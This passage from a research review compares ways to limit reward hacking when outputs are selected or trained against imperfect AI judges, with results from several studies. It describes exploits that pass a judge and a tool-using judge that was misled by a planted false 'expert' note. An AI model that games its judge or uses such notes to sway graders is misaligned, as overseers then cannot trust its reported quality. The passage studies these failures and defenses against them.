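A judge that can solve the problem could supply the answer itself. In the GSM8K experiment, the judge solved far more problems than the policy, which had to answer without its usual reasoning. The method is therefore well suited to auditing or training a weaker model. It helps much less with problems at the limit of the best available model's ability, where accuracy is low and a judge can overstate it most. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a rubric or an executable test instead of an answer, but leaves this to future work.

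### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Pessimistic selection keeps the judge's scores but trusts them less when an output is unusual. The version in *From Curiosity to Caution*, which the paper calls caution, works in three steps:

1. It takes the reward model's internal representation of a response from one of its layers.
2. It trains a small network to predict that representation, using ordinary responses from the generator.
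3. At selection time, it subtracts a penalty from each score and returns the response with the highest result:

adjusted score = reward − λ × (prediction error)²

The network predicts well for responses like those it was trained on and badly for unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. Training it requires prompts but no correct answers. Each selection needs two extra network passes per candidate, which take about as much compute as scoring the candidate.

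In the tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the candidates and a reward model called OASST scored them. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two sets of problems also tested whether it carried over. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates, except in the last row, which gives the reward model's best result at any number of candidates.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
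|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward model at its best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |

Caution prevented most of the damage on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, the combined rule did worse than the reward model would have done with fewer candidates, and ignoring the reward model worked best. Finding the best number of candidates, or learning that the reward model was doing harm, would require correct answers. On GSM8K, results were best when the penalty had 60–80% of the weight, but according to the paper, the right weight is likely to vary with the task and the reward model.

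Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt required the final answer in a fixed form. In the paper's main example, a long, wrong response that did not follow this form dropped from 1st place to 996th out of 1,000 with the penalty.

Caution limits the amplification of rare outputs, so it should do little about common mistakes. The judge in Zhou's code experiment accepted nearly half of all programs, and those programs were the generator's ordinary outputs. Repeated training is also a problem, because an exploit becomes common once the policy has learned it, and a penalty network retrained on the new outputs would treat it as familiar.

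### Following high scores less closely

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit amplification without measuring unfamiliarity. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each candidate a weight

weight = max(0, (score − c)/β)

and chooses c so that the weights average 1. It then returns a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. Suppose four candidates score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With β at 0.05, the rule always returns the first, like best-of-4. With β at 0.2, it returns the first 69% of the time and the second 31%. With β at 0.5, the four probabilities are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%.

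If scores run from 0 to 1, this rule can make an output at most 1 + 1/β times as likely as it was under the generator, or six times as likely at β = 0.2. If one in 1,000 of the generator's outputs contains an exploit, then at most 0.6% of the returned outputs would contain it, however many candidates the system generates. In best-of-1,000, the same exploit would appear in 63% of batches and be returned whenever the judge scored it highest.

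Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, the pessimistic rule keeps quality above a set level as the number of candidates grows, a guarantee that best-of-N lacks. They compared the two rules on three sets of problems with four reward models, using 8,192 candidates per question. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N left GSM8K accuracy 5.6% below the generator's own, while the pessimistic rule left it 0.9% above. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations, but many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the comparison used the best β for each. The ideal β depends on how wrong the judge is, which can't be determined from its scores alone. *From Curiosity to Caution* also objects that the rule is too conservative, because it holds back every unusual output, including the better ones.

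Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduce HedgeTune, a procedure for tuning the strength of steering. It uses a calibration set, in which each output has both a judge's score and a true score, to find the strength at which true quality peaks. It can set N in best-of-N, or λ in soft best-of-N, which returns each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). They also propose drawing the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution, which comes very close to the ideal reweighting behind reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and has only one setting to tune.

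In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the judge's scores misleading for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection yielded about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. Tuning also avoided the decline in a more realistic test, but that test used another reward model's scores in place of true quality.

HedgeTune relies on a claim that true quality has at most one turning point as steering gets stronger. Gui and colleagues' result guarantees this for best-of-N only if Q(u), the average quality at each percentile of the judge's scores, also has at most one turning point. Hedging also can't correct errors in the judge's ranking. With the hypothetical judge that gives its top 1% of scores to worthless outputs, best-of-N can't reach an average value above 0.81 at any N. Soft selection on percentiles reaches only about the same value,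 even with unlimited candidates.

### Judges that can look things up or run code

A loop keeps going when nothing contradicts the judge, and outside evidence can provide that contradiction. The simplest such evidence is the material that the answer depends on. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges with and without the source document. Using a stronger judge did not make up for withholding the document. The best judge without it had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, equivalent to a discrimination of 0.17, while the worst judge with it reached 0.775, or 0.55.

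A judge can also gather its own evidence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds the results of specific checks to a reward model's score. To check a measurable requirement in an instruction, such as a length limit, a language model writes a short Python program and the system runs it on the response. To check factual claims, the system gathers evidence only on the points where two responses differ, which saves searches.

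With GPT-4o mini running the checks, the system picked the better of two responses 72.5% of the time across three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone. On the instruction-following benchmark, removing the code checks lowered its accuracy from 75.5% to 60.4%. The system also chose better answers in best-of-32, and DPO training on its preferences produced a better model.

Only part of this evidence came from outside the language model, because the fact checks relied by default on the model's own knowledge. Using a search engine instead lowered the overall score to 70.3%, possibly because the search results contained irrelevant material. The judge can't change the result of a code check, but a model still writes the code. If that model misinterprets the instruction, its program will run without errors but test the wrong thing.

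*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained judges to write and run code as they reason. These judges outperformed text-only reasoning judges by up to 6.4% when scoring single responses and 7.7% when comparing pairs. The paper leaves training a policy with such a judge to future work, so these gains don't show how accurately the judge would assess outputs optimised to score well with it.

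A judge with access to evidence may not follow it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge with tools that inspected a database migration, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and scored the work 0.99. When it was also given a false note from an "expert" saying that the work had failed, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but lowered its score to 0.70 and failed the work. The note could not have affected a rule that based the verdict directly on the row count, just as a persuasive explanation cannot affect matching.

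### Adding correct answers to training

The remaining option is to pay for some correct labels and train on them alongside the model's own rewards. In Tan and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, correcting even a tenth of the rewards that were too high helped considerably, but they used the answer key to find those errors. A developer without one has to choose which questions to label before knowing where the rewards are wrong.

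Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 questions labelled with answers and 3,000 unlabelled ones. The model averaged 42.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for the best label-free method trained on 45,000 questions. Training on the 1,000 labelled questions alone gave about 39.4%, so the labels account for only about a quarter of that 4.3-point advantage. Adding the 3,000 unlabelled questions with a reward based on the model's confidence gained only 0.6 points.

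TraPO gained 3.2 points by choosing which unlabelled questions to use. It records how often the model gives the rewarded answer to each question as training proceeds. The rewarded answer is the correct one for labelled questions and the majority one for the others. An unlabelled question enters training only if its record resembles the average record of the labelled ones. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, TraPO beat training on 45,000 labelled ones. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, also reports beating full supervision with 10% of the labels.

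Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that the choice of questions to label matters a great deal. Training on majority votes alone collapsed, as in earlier studies, unless the researchers left out questions whose majority answer was wrong. With a limited labelling budget, labelling randomly chosen questions did not prevent the collapse, but labelling the questions where a label would most change the training signal did.

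They measure that change by calculating GRPO's rescaled rewards once with the majority answer as the label and once with the correct answer, then taking the distance between the two sets. In the earlier example of 16 attempts, where ten share a wrong answer and four are right, the distance is 7.5. If none of the 16 had been right, it would be 4.0, because a correct label would stop the wrong answer from earning a reward, but there would be no right answer to reinforce.

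Calculating this distance requires the correct answer, so the practical method, CARE, estimates the distance instead. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, and training keeps the questions whose majority answer is probably right. A second classifier estimates the distance for the rest. CARE gets labels for the questions with the highest estimates and drops the others. With labels for 20% of the questions, it consistently beat TTRL, the majority-vote method, and came much closer to the results of training with all the labels.

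When the model also writes its own questions, labelled examples can keep the questions from drifting. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the question-writing model a few human-labelled examples in each round and trains the answering model on a mixture of human and synthetic questions. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 3.0 points higher on mathematics than with R-Zero, an unguided version of the same idea. It also matched a model trained on 20 times as much human data.

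In these results, a useful share of labels was somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of the training questions, provided that the method also filtered the unlabelled ones. Yang, Zhu, Wang and their colleagues used questions with one correct answer, and that answer was the label. Human ratings of essays or advice are noisier and cost more to collect, so the same shares may not be enough for open-ended work. For any task, the labels used in training can't also serve as the held-out check, so a developer has to pay for a second set.
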